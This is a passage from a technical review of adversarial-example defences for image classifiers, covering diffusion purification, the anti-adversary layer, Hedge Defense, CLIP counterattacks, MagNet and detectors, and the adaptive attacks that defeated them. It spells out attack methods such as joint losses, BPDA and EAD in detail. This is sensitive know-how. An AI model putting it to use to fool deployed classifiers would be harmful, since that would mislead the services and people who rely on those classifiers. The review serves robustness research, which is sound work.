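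The search stays within a Euclidean radius of the input, and that radius plays the part that the noise level plays in DiffPure. A full 8/255 perturbation has a length of 1.74. On CIFAR-10 at that budget, with 20 steps of PGD in each attack, the results were:

| Radius | Clean | Oblivious attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 86.7% | 63.4% |
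| 3 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Tuning the radius on the easier test, where the attacker ignores the defence, would lead to choosing the smallest radius, which does worst when the attacker targets the defence.

Hoang and colleagues' white-box attacker knew even the fixed noise, but the attack used BPDA, replacing the purifier's gradient with the identity. Lee and Kim had found that such substitutes can make diffusion-based defences look much stronger than they are, so the true figure may be well below 69.1%. PurSAMERE also differs from the usual setup by training the classifier on both purified and ordinary images.

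### What it costs to run

A static model labels an image with one pass through one network. The generative defences need far more, as a count from the published settings shows:

| Defence | Work before the classifier runs |
|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator |
| PixelDefend | 3,072 values chosen in sequence for a CIFAR-10 image |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | about 100 denoising steps |
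| NADD | 29 denoising steps on ImageNet |
| TARO, two noise levels | 40 denoiser passes per run, with 20 runs averaged in the main tests |
| PurSAMERE | 1,856 forward and backward passes through the score network |

With diffusion models, the computation required grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps, which *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) identifies as the main obstacle to practical use. Nguyen and colleagues timed three defences on ImageNet images with one H100 GPU. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per image, NADD took 1.08 seconds, and Lee and Kim's eight-round defence took 47 seconds. NADD was therefore about four times as fast as DiffPure and about 43 times as fast as the eight-round defence, slightly less than the 47-fold speed-up advertised for that comparison. A ResNet-50 classifier alone typically needs a few milliseconds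 on such hardware, so even NADD makes each prediction hundreds of times slower.

TARO's published timing looks much better, at 1.38 seconds for a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images on an A100 GPU, but it covers a single run of 5 optimisation steps. The main tests averaged 20 runs of 20 steps each, which would take about 110 seconds per batch, or 0.9 seconds for each 32 × 32 image, if time scales in proportion.

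Testing is even slower, because an attack has to run the purifier many times. A 20-step attack with 20 random draws per step purifies each image 400 times. At DiffPure's speed on ImageNet, that takes nearly half an hour per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. This is why most of the robust accuracies for diffusion defences come from 512 images or fewer, and why the defences' designers often approximate the gradient.

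## Moving the input with the classifier's own gradient

The anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues moves the input with the classifier's own gradient, which takes only a few extra passes through a network the defender already has. The generative defences, by contrast, need a second model that has learned what normal images look like, and most of them run it dozens or hundreds of times per input.

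### The anti-adversary layer

The layer works as follows:

1. Run the classifier f on the input x and record the predicted label ŷ.
2. Start with γ = 0 and repeat K times: γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ)).
3. Return the classifier's output for x + γ.

Step 2 is PGD with the sign reversed and the predicted label ŷ in place of the correct one, so each iteration raises the classifier's confidence in ŷ. The main settings are K = 2 iterations and a step size of α = 0.15. γ has no separate size limit, so a pixel value can change by up to 0.3, or about 76/255, which is nearly ten times the usual attacker's limit. The change is visible, but the modified image goes only to the classifier.

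The layer needs K + 1 forward and K backward passes. Croce and colleagues measured a running time about eight times that of the static model, partly because the original code makes one unnecessary forward pass. This is still much faster than a diffusion model.

### A theorem about queries

Alfarra and colleagues support the layer with a theorem about SimBA, an attack that only submits inputs and reads the confidence scores. SimBA picks a pixel value at random, tries raising and lowering it by a small ε, and keeps whichever change increases the loss. If the layer moves that pixel value back by (1 − c)·ε after each change, leaving the attacker with net progress of c·ε, the theorem gives SimBA a larger query budget for reaching a given precision. When the layer cancels half of each step, the budget grows by a factor of between 1.33 and 2. When it cancels the whole step or more, the attack never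 succeeds.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss and small steps. The version in the appendix also assumes that if the loss rises in one direction, it falls in the opposite one, and that the classifier labels the input correctly. The layer must also step along the direction the attacker has just drawn at random, which a real layer has no access to.

Even under these assumptions, the result does not prove that the attack takes longer, because it compares numbers of queries that are sufficient for the attack, not the minimum needed. The proof also treats the layer's step as a permanent change to the attacker's stored image. A real attacker keeps the image and resubmits it with a further change each time, so the small changes accumulate whatever the layer does between queries.

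### The claimed gain and the re-test

In the main result, the layer raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 60.53% to 79.21%. The classifier was trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a form of adversarial training. Four other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers gained about as much, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

Croce and colleagues re-tested the same classifier with two attacks. They used an automated version of PGD to compute adversarial examples on the static model, then fed those examples to the defended model. They also ran RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, with 10,000 queries.

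| Attack | Static model | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, run by Alfarra and colleagues | 60.53% | 79.21% |
| RayS, labels only | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Transfer from the static model | 63.7% | 63.7% |

The layer made no difference in either re-test.

### Why the boundary stays where it was

The layer keeps the static model's decision boundary, except in rare cases where a large step overshoots. Each step raises the probability of ŷ, which was already the most probable class, so the label stays the same. Any perturbation that fools the static model therefore also fools the defended one.

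The 60.53% that AutoAttack measured on the static model is therefore also an upper bound for the defended model. The defended model's figure is higher only because AutoAttack failed to find adversarial examples known to exist.

In the plane example, the classifier returns the sign of x₁ + 3·x₂, although only the sign of x₁ should matter. Take the input (0.6, −0.3), an attacked version of the clean point (0.6, 0). Its score is −0.3, so the classifier wrongly labels it negative. Lowering either coordinate lowers the score, so two signed steps of 0.15 away from the boundary subtract 0.3 from each coordinate and move the input to (0.3, −0.6). The score is now −1.5, which puts the input five times as far from the boundary, still on the wrong side. Projecting the attacked input onto the line x₂ = 0 would have recovered (0.6, 0), which the classifier labels correctly.

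For any input with score s, the layer returns s + 1.2 if s is positive and s − 1.2 if it is negative. The sign never changes, but the layer never returns a score between −1.2 and 1.2. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence never falls below 77%, even for an input right next to the boundary.

This is how the layer misleads attacks that rely on confidence. In a deep network the jump can be much larger. Once the top logit leads by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to 1 and the cross-entropy loss to 0. The loss is then flat, so PGD gets no usable gradient, and an attack that compares scores gets the same score for helpful and useless changes.

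### Attackers who can only send queries

Alfarra and colleagues concede that whatever fools the static model also fools the layer. But they argue that an attacker with full access is the least realistic kind, because commercial services usually don't disclose their models. The layer looks very strong against attackers who query the model for confidence scores. Under 10,000 queries of one such attack, NES, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 4.8% accuracy without the layer and 72.7% with it.

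The reply is weak because these attackers don't have to use the scores. They can look only at the labels, which the layer leaves unchanged. RayS does this, and it needs less information about the system than Alfarra and colleagues think a realistic attacker would have.

They ran their own label-only test on 100 images. Under one attack, accuracy was 86% both with and without the layer. Under another, it was 85% without the layer and 86% with it, a difference of one image. Clean accuracy on these images was 88%, so the attacks barely worked even on the static model, which AutoAttack could bring down to about 60%. The test was therefore too weak to show whether the layer helps against label-only attacks.

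A service can block NES completely, without extra computation, by not returning scores. Label-only attacks would still work as well as they do against the layer.

### Raising the loss of every class

A defence could avoid relying on the classifier's current label, since it may be wrong. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hedge Defense, which starts from a random point within 8/255 of the input and takes 20 gradient steps that raise the sum of the losses for all classes. The idea is that adversarial training makes the loss flatter for the correct class than for the others, so these steps should raise the loss more for the wrong label than for the correct one.

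How far the method really distrusts the current label depends on the probabilities. With C classes, the derivative of the summed loss with respect to the logit of class c is

C · p_c − 1

where p_c is the probability of that class. With ten classes, the steps push up every class that has more than a 10% probability and push down the rest. Suppose an attacked dog gets 50% for "cat" and 40% for "dog". Both are pushed up, with weights of 4 and 3, and "dog" can overtake if its logit responds more strongly to the pixels. If the attack has reached 99.9% for "cat", then "dog" is pushed down with everything else, and the method reinforces the wrong label.

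With two classes, the class above 50% always gains, so Hedge Defense moves the input in the same direction as the anti-adversary layer. It would also push (0.6, −0.3) deeper into the wrong class. Wu and colleagues give a two-class example in which the method repairs an attacked input, but they lower the sum of two raw scores instead of raising the summed cross-entropy that the algorithm uses. With the cross-entropy, the input in that example moves the wrong way. They note that even their version makes things worse if the correct class has the steeper slope.

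The published results fit this account. On an ordinarily trained network, where PGD produces very confident errors, accuracy under PGD was 0% with and without Hedge Defense. On the best adversarially trained network, whose predictions are less extreme, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. When an image counts as correct only if it withstands each of nine attacks, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%.

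Wu and colleagues computed these attacks on the static model. Croce and colleagues attacked the defence itself. They used BPDA, averaged over four random starts, and shortened the defence to 5 steps while computing the attack. They then tested the results on the full 20-step version, using 1,000 images and three adversarially trained classifiers:

| Classifier | Static model | Hedge Defense, attack on the static model | Hedge Defense, worst case of both attacks |
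|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal et al. (2020) | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Carmon et al. (2019) | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The gain of 3 to 9 points in the middle column disappears once the attacker takes the defence into account. On the first classifier, the defended system does slightly worse than the static model and takes 46 times as long to run.

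### Pushing a CLIP image away from where it started

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It turns images and texts, such as "a photo of a dog", into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. To classify an image, it picks the class whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image's embedding. This lets CLIP classify images into categories it wasn't trained on, but it has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks.

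Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed test-time counterattacks, or TTC. The defence ignores labels altogether and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

within 4/255, where f(x) is now the embedding. The reasoning is that an attack has trapped the image in a bad region of the embedding space, so almost anywhere else is better. For a clean image this is harmful, and TTC therefore starts with a test. It adds random noise and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. If it moves by 20% or more, TTC treats the image as clean and stops there. If it moves less, TTC takes the image to be "falsely stable" and runs the counterattack for two to five steps.

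Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets against 10-step PGD attacks computed on CLIP alone. At a budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy rose from 2.7% to 39.2% and clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 56.0% because TTC needed more steps against the stronger attack.

They also adapted the two older methods to CLIP. The anti-adversary layer reached 12.0% at 1/255, and Hedge Defense 13.8%. The first figure is surprising, since a layer that never changes a label would have stayed at CLIP's own 2.7%. On CLIP the steps evidently do change labels, including some that were correct, because clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.4%. The argument that the layer inherits the boundary therefore depends on the steps raising confidence in the current label, as intended.

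### Re-tests of the CLIP defences

Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could target TTC by approximating the counterattack with a single gradient step and running PGD through it, but they report no results. Two later papers on rival defences report some.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, ran two attacks directly on TTC, using six datasets at 4/255. One was designed to make the counterattack move the embedding less. The other raised both the classification loss and the distance moved by the counterattack. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, ran a longer PGD attack on CLIP alone and another attack aimed at MAC, their successor to TTC.

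| Attack at 4/255 | Tested by | Datasets | TTC's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD on CLIP alone | Xing and colleagues | 16 | 20.6% |
| 100-step PGD on CLIP alone | Kim and Um | 10 | 6.8% |
| Attack aimed at MAC | Kim and Um | 10 | 2.4% |
| 10-step PGD on CLIP alone | Su and Balogh | 6 | 16.5% |
| Attack that raises loss and movement | Su and Balogh | 6 | 2.8% |
| Attack that reduces movement | Su and Balogh | 6 | 1.3% |

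The averages cover different datasets, but the decline also appears within individual datasets. On Food101, a set of food photographs, TTC had 17.9% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 3.6% under 100. *TTP* (2025), which proposes another defence for CLIP, also reports 6.8% for TTC under 100 steps. So an attacker who doesn't know about TTC can still overcome most of its protection by running an ordinary attack for longer. Su and Balogh attacked TTC directly in about 0.15 seconds per image.

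The successors do better but lose most of their robustness in the same way. MAC runs the counterattack on the image and on one slightly altered copy, and scales the counterattack by an estimate of how badly each is corrupted. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 45.2% when the attack targeted CLIP alone and 17.5% when the attack took MAC into account.

ATAC corrects the image's embedding rather than its pixels. It flips and rotates the image, measures how the embedding shifts, and, if the shifts point in similar directions, moves the embedding far along a line that they define. On the same six datasets, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 7.2% under an attack designed against it.

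Against attackers unaware of the defence, ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly over 13 datasets but only 60.2% of clean ones, a clear warning sign that it was recovering the correct label from the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 98% when the attacker could change each pixel value by half its full range. An attack that increases the loss of the correct label pushes the embedding directly away from that label, and Su and Balogh show that ATAC works partly by detecting this direction and reversing it. An attacker who knows this can choose an attack that reveals less about the correct label. Average accuracy fell from 81% to 54% when Su and Balogh stopped the attack as soon as the label changed, and to 35% when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong label.

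### The right direction depends on whether there was an attack

The anti-adversary layer relies on the classifier's label, which works for clean inputs but fails for successful attacks. TTC has the opposite problem. In the plane example, the attacked point (0.6, −0.3) and the clean point (−0.3, 0) have the same score, −0.3, and the same gradient. A rule that uses only the classifier's score and gradient must therefore move them in the same direction, but the attacked point needs a higher score and the clean point already has the right label. A detector can distinguish them by measuring x₂, the distance from the line of normal data.

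Wu and colleagues want a perturbation that helps attacked inputs and barely affects the rest, because a defender doesn't know which inputs are adversarial. TTC uses a noise test to try to identify them first. Its results show why accurate identification matters. TTC raises overall accuracy only if more than about 5% of inputs are attacked with its settings for weak attacks, or about 21% with its settings for strong attacks, even if no attacker knows about TTC.

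How far to move the input also depends on the attack. Xing and colleagues recommend at most three steps if the attack's strength is unknown, because further steps can damage the image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 59.7% without TTC, 49.4% with two steps and 34.0% with five. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that defences with a fixed intervention don't stay robust when the attack is stronger than the one they were set up for.

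TTC's noise test also relies on how stable an image is under noise, which the attacker can control. Xing and colleagues found that small noise moves adversarial images less than clean ones, while Wu and colleagues had found adversarial images to be fragile. The two findings are compatible because they come from different attacks. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, random noise of up to 8/255 raised accuracy from 0.04% to 84% against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works and so stops just across the decision boundary. The same noise left accuracy at 0% against PGD, which continues past the boundary. An attacker can stop anywhere between these extremes, depending on how stable the image needs to look.

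*Beyond False Stability* (2026) keeps the existing counterattacks and changes only the test that triggers them, replacing it with one based on stronger noise. Its experiments use attacks computed on CLIP without any defence, so they don't show whether the new test is harder to evade on purpose.

### Moving the input before the attack

The difficulty disappears if someone can move the input before an attacker touches it. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2021) considers a person who uploads a photograph to an automatic tagging service, and an attacker who intercepts the upload and perturbs it. Because the owner has the photograph first, they can alter it slightly before uploading it so that the classifier's label is harder for the attacker to change.

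In the plane example, the clean point (0.6, 0) is 0.19 from the boundary. Moving it 0.3 straight away from the boundary puts it at about (0.69, 0.28), which is 0.49 from the boundary. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 could flip the label before the move but not after it. The anti-adversary layer makes this kind of move. The move helps here because it comes before the attack, when the label is still correct.

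In a deep network, the direction that raises confidence is not always the one that leads furthest from the boundary. Moon and colleagues therefore simulate the attack. Let x₀ be the original image and xᵣ the modified one. They solve

minimise over xᵣ the maximum over x′ of L(f(x′), ŷ), subject to ‖xᵣ − x₀‖ ≤ δ and ‖x′ − xᵣ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the owner's budget and ε the attacker's. Each round runs PGD from several random starting points around xᵣ, averages the gradients of the loss at the attacked images, and moves xᵣ against that average. If the result is more than δ from the original, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point. They also propose a way of training the classifier so that more images have such a safe point nearby.

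The method uses the classifier's own prediction ŷ as the label, because photographs rarely come with one. If that prediction is wrong, moving the input away from the decision boundary makes the error harder to change. A photograph's owner can avoid this by checking the label first, but a service that receives inputs from strangers cannot.

Moon and colleagues report better robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including against an attacker who knows the method. But they count an attack as successful only if the image ends up within ε of the original photograph, which the owner has discarded. This makes the attack harder, and a misclassified image just outside that range counts as a failure even if nobody could see the difference. Discarding the original gives only partial protection. In the plane, the owner moves every input in the same direction, so an attacker who knows the length of the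 move can subtract it and recover the original exactly. A deep network's gradient varies from point to point, which makes the original harder to guess.

Digital signatures are an alternative to this method. Someone who can modify an image before the attacker sees it can also sign it, which would expose any later change. Pre-emptive robustification is more useful where the signature would be broken by ordinary processing, for instance because the service compresses or resizes images in transit.

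Finally, moving the input can interfere with a detector that runs later. In the plane example, the protected point lies 0.28 from the line of normal data, almost as far as the attacked point (0.6, −0.3). A detector strict enough to reject the attacked point would nearly reject the protected one too, so anyone who combines the two defenses has to calibrate the detector on images that the owner has already modified.

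## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector and the transformation

A detector, a transformation and a classifier together form one function, which takes an image and returns either a label or a refusal. An attacker who knows all three needs an image that is close to the original, passes the detector, and is misclassified after the transformation. A fair test therefore optimises against the whole function rather than the classifier alone.

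Gradient descent can only minimise a single quantity, so the evaluator takes the size of the perturbation and adds a penalty for each condition that the image does not yet meet. The sum is called a joint loss. Minimising it requires gradients through the detector and the transformation, which autoencoders supply as readily as the classifier does. (Defences that block gradients or use randomness also need BPDA or EOT.)

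### The plane example with a detector

In the plane example, the clean input (0.6, 0) is 0.19 from the undefended classifier's boundary. With an imperfect autoencoder that keeps half of x₂, the system classifies by the sign of x₁ + 1.5·x₂, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.33.

The shortest such perturbation leads to about (0.42, −0.28). The autoencoder changes x₂ by half its value, so the reconstruction error there is 0.14. A detector that rejects errors above 0.1 accepts only inputs with x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, so it stops this attack. The nearest point where an attack still succeeds is (0.3, −0.2), at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. The detector therefore increases the perturbation the attacker needs by only 0.03.

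The same defence stops every attempt by an oblivious attacker, who moves the input by the shortest route to the static model's boundary and then further in the same direction. The autoencoder corrects perturbations up to a length of 0.21, and the detector rejects longer ones. A test that varied only the attack's strength would therefore give the defence a score of 100%.

A stricter threshold makes the attack harder. The attacker needs a perturbation of 0.46 when the threshold is 0.05, and 0.6 when it is zero, the same as for a perfect projection. But a threshold of zero also rejects every normal input that noise has moved slightly off the line.

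### The attack on MagNet

Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet with a joint loss in November 2017. MagNet's designers, Meng and Chen, had already conceded the white-box case and claimed only that choosing randomly among autoencoders protects against a grey-box attacker. Carlini and Wagner therefore tested the grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the classifier and the design of the defence but not the defender's trained autoencoders.

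They trained 32 autoencoders of their own to use as detectors and reformers, while the defender used 16 different ones. Let Rⱼ be the j-th reformer, Dⱼ the j-th detector's score, τⱼ its threshold and t the target label. The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max( largest other logit for Rⱼ(x′) − Zₜ(Rⱼ(x′)), −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 )

The middle term is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss, computed after passing the image through each of the 32 reformers and summed. It reaches its minimum only when the target label leads by at least κ for every reformer. The last term is zero once every local detector accepts the image.

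Two settings gave the attack a safety margin for the transfer to the defender's copies. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 1 instead of 0, so that the target label would have a small lead. They also set the thresholds on their own detectors to flag 1% of normal images, while the defender's flagged only 0.1%. An image that passes the stricter detectors can score somewhat worse on the defender's and still get through.

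Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, picking a wrong target label at random for each image. The attack ran for 10,000 gradient steps, with a binary search for c and d together. They then submitted the resulting images to the defender's system.

| Dataset | System | Attack success | Mean Euclidean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | undefended | 100% | 1.64 |
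| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | undefended | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet raised the necessary distortion by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The gain is small in absolute terms, since a distortion of 0.45 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 2/255 per colour value. The test was also harder for the attacker than Meng and Chen's, which counted any wrong label as a success. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds, and they expect tuning to lower the distortion further.

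Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet from the paper because the public code did not include it, and they give the defender a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is Meng and Chen's setting for MNIST. This weakens the CIFAR-10 result, because the published CIFAR-10 detectors each flag 0.5% or 1% of normal images, and those stricter settings would have removed some or all of the attacker's margin. An attacker could restore the margin by training against detectors that flag, say, 5% of normal images, though this would probably add a little more distortion.

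### Why choosing an autoencoder at random did not help

In their own test, Meng and Chen attacked one autoencoder at a time, with κ = 0, and found that examples that barely fool one fail on the others. This result does not rule out a perturbation that fools them all.

Suppose that, in the plane, the defender has no detector and picks at random among three autoencoders, which keep 40%, 50% and 60% of x₂. The attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.38 to fool the first, 0.33 to fool the second and 0.29 to fool the third. The perturbation of length 0.29 fools only the third autoencoder, but the one of length 0.38 fools all three, so the attacker can ignore the random choice by using a slightly larger perturbation.

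MagNet's autoencoders have the same architecture and learn the same task from the same kind of images. They are so small that they probably all end up as similar smoothing filters. A perturbation that gets past 32 of them has to exploit properties they share, which the defender's autoencoders also have.

Because the attacker adjusts 3,072 values to fool 32 particular networks, the attack could have overfit to those networks, as a classifier can overfit a small training set. The defender's 16 autoencoders, which the attacker had not seen, serve as the test set. The attack succeeded on them at rates of 99% and 100%, so overfitting was not a problem.

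A larger pool would not change much, so the comparison with cryptographic keys fails. The attacker only has to train enough copies to represent the pool, not match its size, and networks this small take little compute to train.

### A transformation that enlarged the perturbation

Carlini and Wagner also tested APE-GAN, whose generator cleans an image in a single pass. Its designers had trained it on examples from the fast gradient sign method and claimed robustness to many other attacks. Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack, without a special loss, on the generator and the classifier together, and it succeeded every time. Mean distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10.

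They then looked at what the generator did to the attacked images. The adversarial examples were at an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the repaired images were at 5.8. The generator had made the damage worse. Faint lines in the attacked digits came out of it more pronounced. (Neither number matches the mean distortions above, so they probably come from another measure or another set of images, but the comparison between them still holds.)

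The autoencoder in the plane example can't do this, because it always shrinks x₂. A deep generator has no such guarantee, because it is a neural network with adversarial examples of its own. An attacker can look for inputs that the generator transforms badly as well as inputs that the classifier mislabels.

### An attack that did not need to know about MagNet

Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew MagNet's design. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker could get past it without knowing that it was there. They used EAD, the elastic-net attack, on the undefended classifier. EAD adds one term to the Carlini-Wagner loss:

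c · (classification loss) + ‖x′ − x‖² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁

The L1 norm favours perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged. After each gradient step, EAD resets every pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and moves the others β closer to theirs. This makes the perturbation sparser and concentrates it on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. With β = 0, EAD is the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

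Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack got at most 10% of its examples past MagNet on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. EAD got 90% past on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. Most of its best results came at κ = 15, in the intermediate range where the reformer and the detectors are both weak. Meng and Chen had found no such weak range on MNIST.

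Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet, with advice from Meng. They increased the number of filters per layer in the autoencoders from 3 to 256, and on MNIST they added the two divergence detectors that the CIFAR-10 version already has.

| Version of MagNet | EAD's best success on MNIST | EAD's best success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| Divergence detectors added | 55.6% | – |
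| 256 filters per layer | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| Both changes | 66.3% | – |

The larger autoencoders defended better against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack but worse against EAD. This may be because they reproduce images more faithfully, including a few strongly altered pixels. The divergence detectors helped, but they reduced MagNet's clean accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 97.8%.

These figures need some caution. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published results with the networks they trained. Their copy stopped only 48% of the Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at the worst κ, whereas Meng and Chen reported more than 80% at every κ. The attacks' success rates are also the best over several settings, and an oblivious attacker could not have tested those settings on MagNet to find the best one. On MNIST, the published L1 norms of EAD's perturbations are smaller than their Euclidean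 norms, which is impossible, so the distortion figures are unreliable. Even so, the gap between the two attacks on the same copy of MagNet is too large to dismiss, especially on MNIST. MagNet's success against oblivious attackers therefore depended on which attacks Meng and Chen had tried.

### Feature squeezing and combinations of weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining weak defences produces a much stronger one. They started with feature squeezing and first attacked each squeezer separately, using images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

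Median smoothing was simple to attack because the attackers could build the filter into the network and run the usual optimisation. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left it out of the optimisation, rounded the image after every step to check whether it was adversarial, and restarted from many random points. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Squeezer | Dataset | Distortion without it | Distortion with it |
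|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 1 bit | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| 3 × 3 median filter | MNIST | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.205 |

Smoothing did not increase the distortion that the attacker needed, and a 5 × 5 filter on MNIST halved it, to 0.61. Rounding roughly tripled the distortion needed on MNIST and quadrupled it on CIFAR-10, although He and colleagues still call the CIFAR-10 changes imperceptible. To get past the combined detector, an attacked image must have nearly the same class probabilities before and after squeezing. He and colleagues found such images too, and concluded that the combination was not much stronger than rounding alone.

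Xu and colleagues, who designed feature squeezing, objected that this attack could change any pixel by any amount. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit on MNIST, its success rate fell to 0% for targeted attacks and 1% for untargeted ones. The objection has some merit on MNIST, where a change of 0.3 rarely moves a pixel past the rounding cutoff, but much less on CIFAR-10, where many colour values lie close to a cutoff. The attack was also designed to keep the Euclidean distance small, so its failure under a per-pixel limit doesn't show that an attack designed for that limit would fail. The stronger attack settings in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* got past the detector on both datasets with minimal visible distortion.

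Xu and colleagues also suggested choosing the squeezers' settings at random so that the attacker can't know the exact operation. Random selection has the same weakness here as in MagNet's random autoencoders if one perturbation works for most of the possible settings.

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently. Attacking all three took little more distortion than attacking the strongest one alone. He and colleagues found that adaptive adversarial examples often transfer from one defence to another, which may explain why adding detectors helps so little. Each new detector only adds a penalty term to the attacker's joint loss, and if the detectors react to similar features, an image that evades the strictest one already nearly evades the rest.

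### Ten detectors from before MagNet

Six months before the attack on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten other detection methods. Several of them use a second network to tell adversarial images from normal ones. For these, Carlini and Wagner built a combined classifier G with one extra class, "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each of the N ordinary classes

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · (largest ordinary logit)

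Here D(x) is the detector's output, which is positive if it flags the image. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the largest logit exactly when the detector flags the image. The attacker can then run an ordinary targeted attack on G, and any image that reaches the target label has fooled both the classifier and the detector. The formula keeps G on the same scale as the logits because the attack works badly when parts of its loss differ by orders of magnitude.

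| What the detector uses | Dataset | Distortion without it | Distortion with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second network that sees the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network that sees inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of training images with similar features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when random neurons are switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

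The density detector was the strongest of the ten on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more normal than the original images. Another detector used the principal components of the image, the directions in which the data vary most. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero and standard attacks change them. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference between normal and adversarial images disappeared.

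The detector that switches off random neurons still caught 60% of the attacks made using the combined classifier G. It measures disagreement in the probabilities, which give poor gradients when the network is confident. Carlini and Wagner then fixed a number of random draws, treated each as a separate network, and minimised the sum of their ordinary losses. An image that all these networks confidently label as the target causes no disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, which was still too small to see. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. They later used the same summed loss against MagNet's autoencoders.

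How well a defense performs can depend heavily on whether the attacker targets the whole system. A simple 3 × 3 blur undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as one more layer of the network and attacked the combined system, the distortion needed to fool it did not increase.

### Detectors that test how stable a prediction is

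By 2020, most designers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors. All were weaker than claimed, although the designers of nearly all of them had run such tests.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to an image and measures how much this shrinks the predicted class's lead over each other class. MagNet's divergence detector is similar but uses an autoencoder instead of noise. Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the detector catches standard attacks for two reasons. PGD makes the lead abnormally large, so noise reduces it a lot, while Carlini-Wagner stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily flips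 the label. An adversarial image with an ordinary lead, at an ordinary distance from the boundary, would go undetected.

To find one, they took a normal image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

so that the attacked image would have the logits of a normal member of the wrong class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Averaging the same loss over random noise brought detection down to 0%, which is below the detector's rate of false alarms on normal images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise in their own test, but with the usual PGD loss, which still pushes the lead too high.

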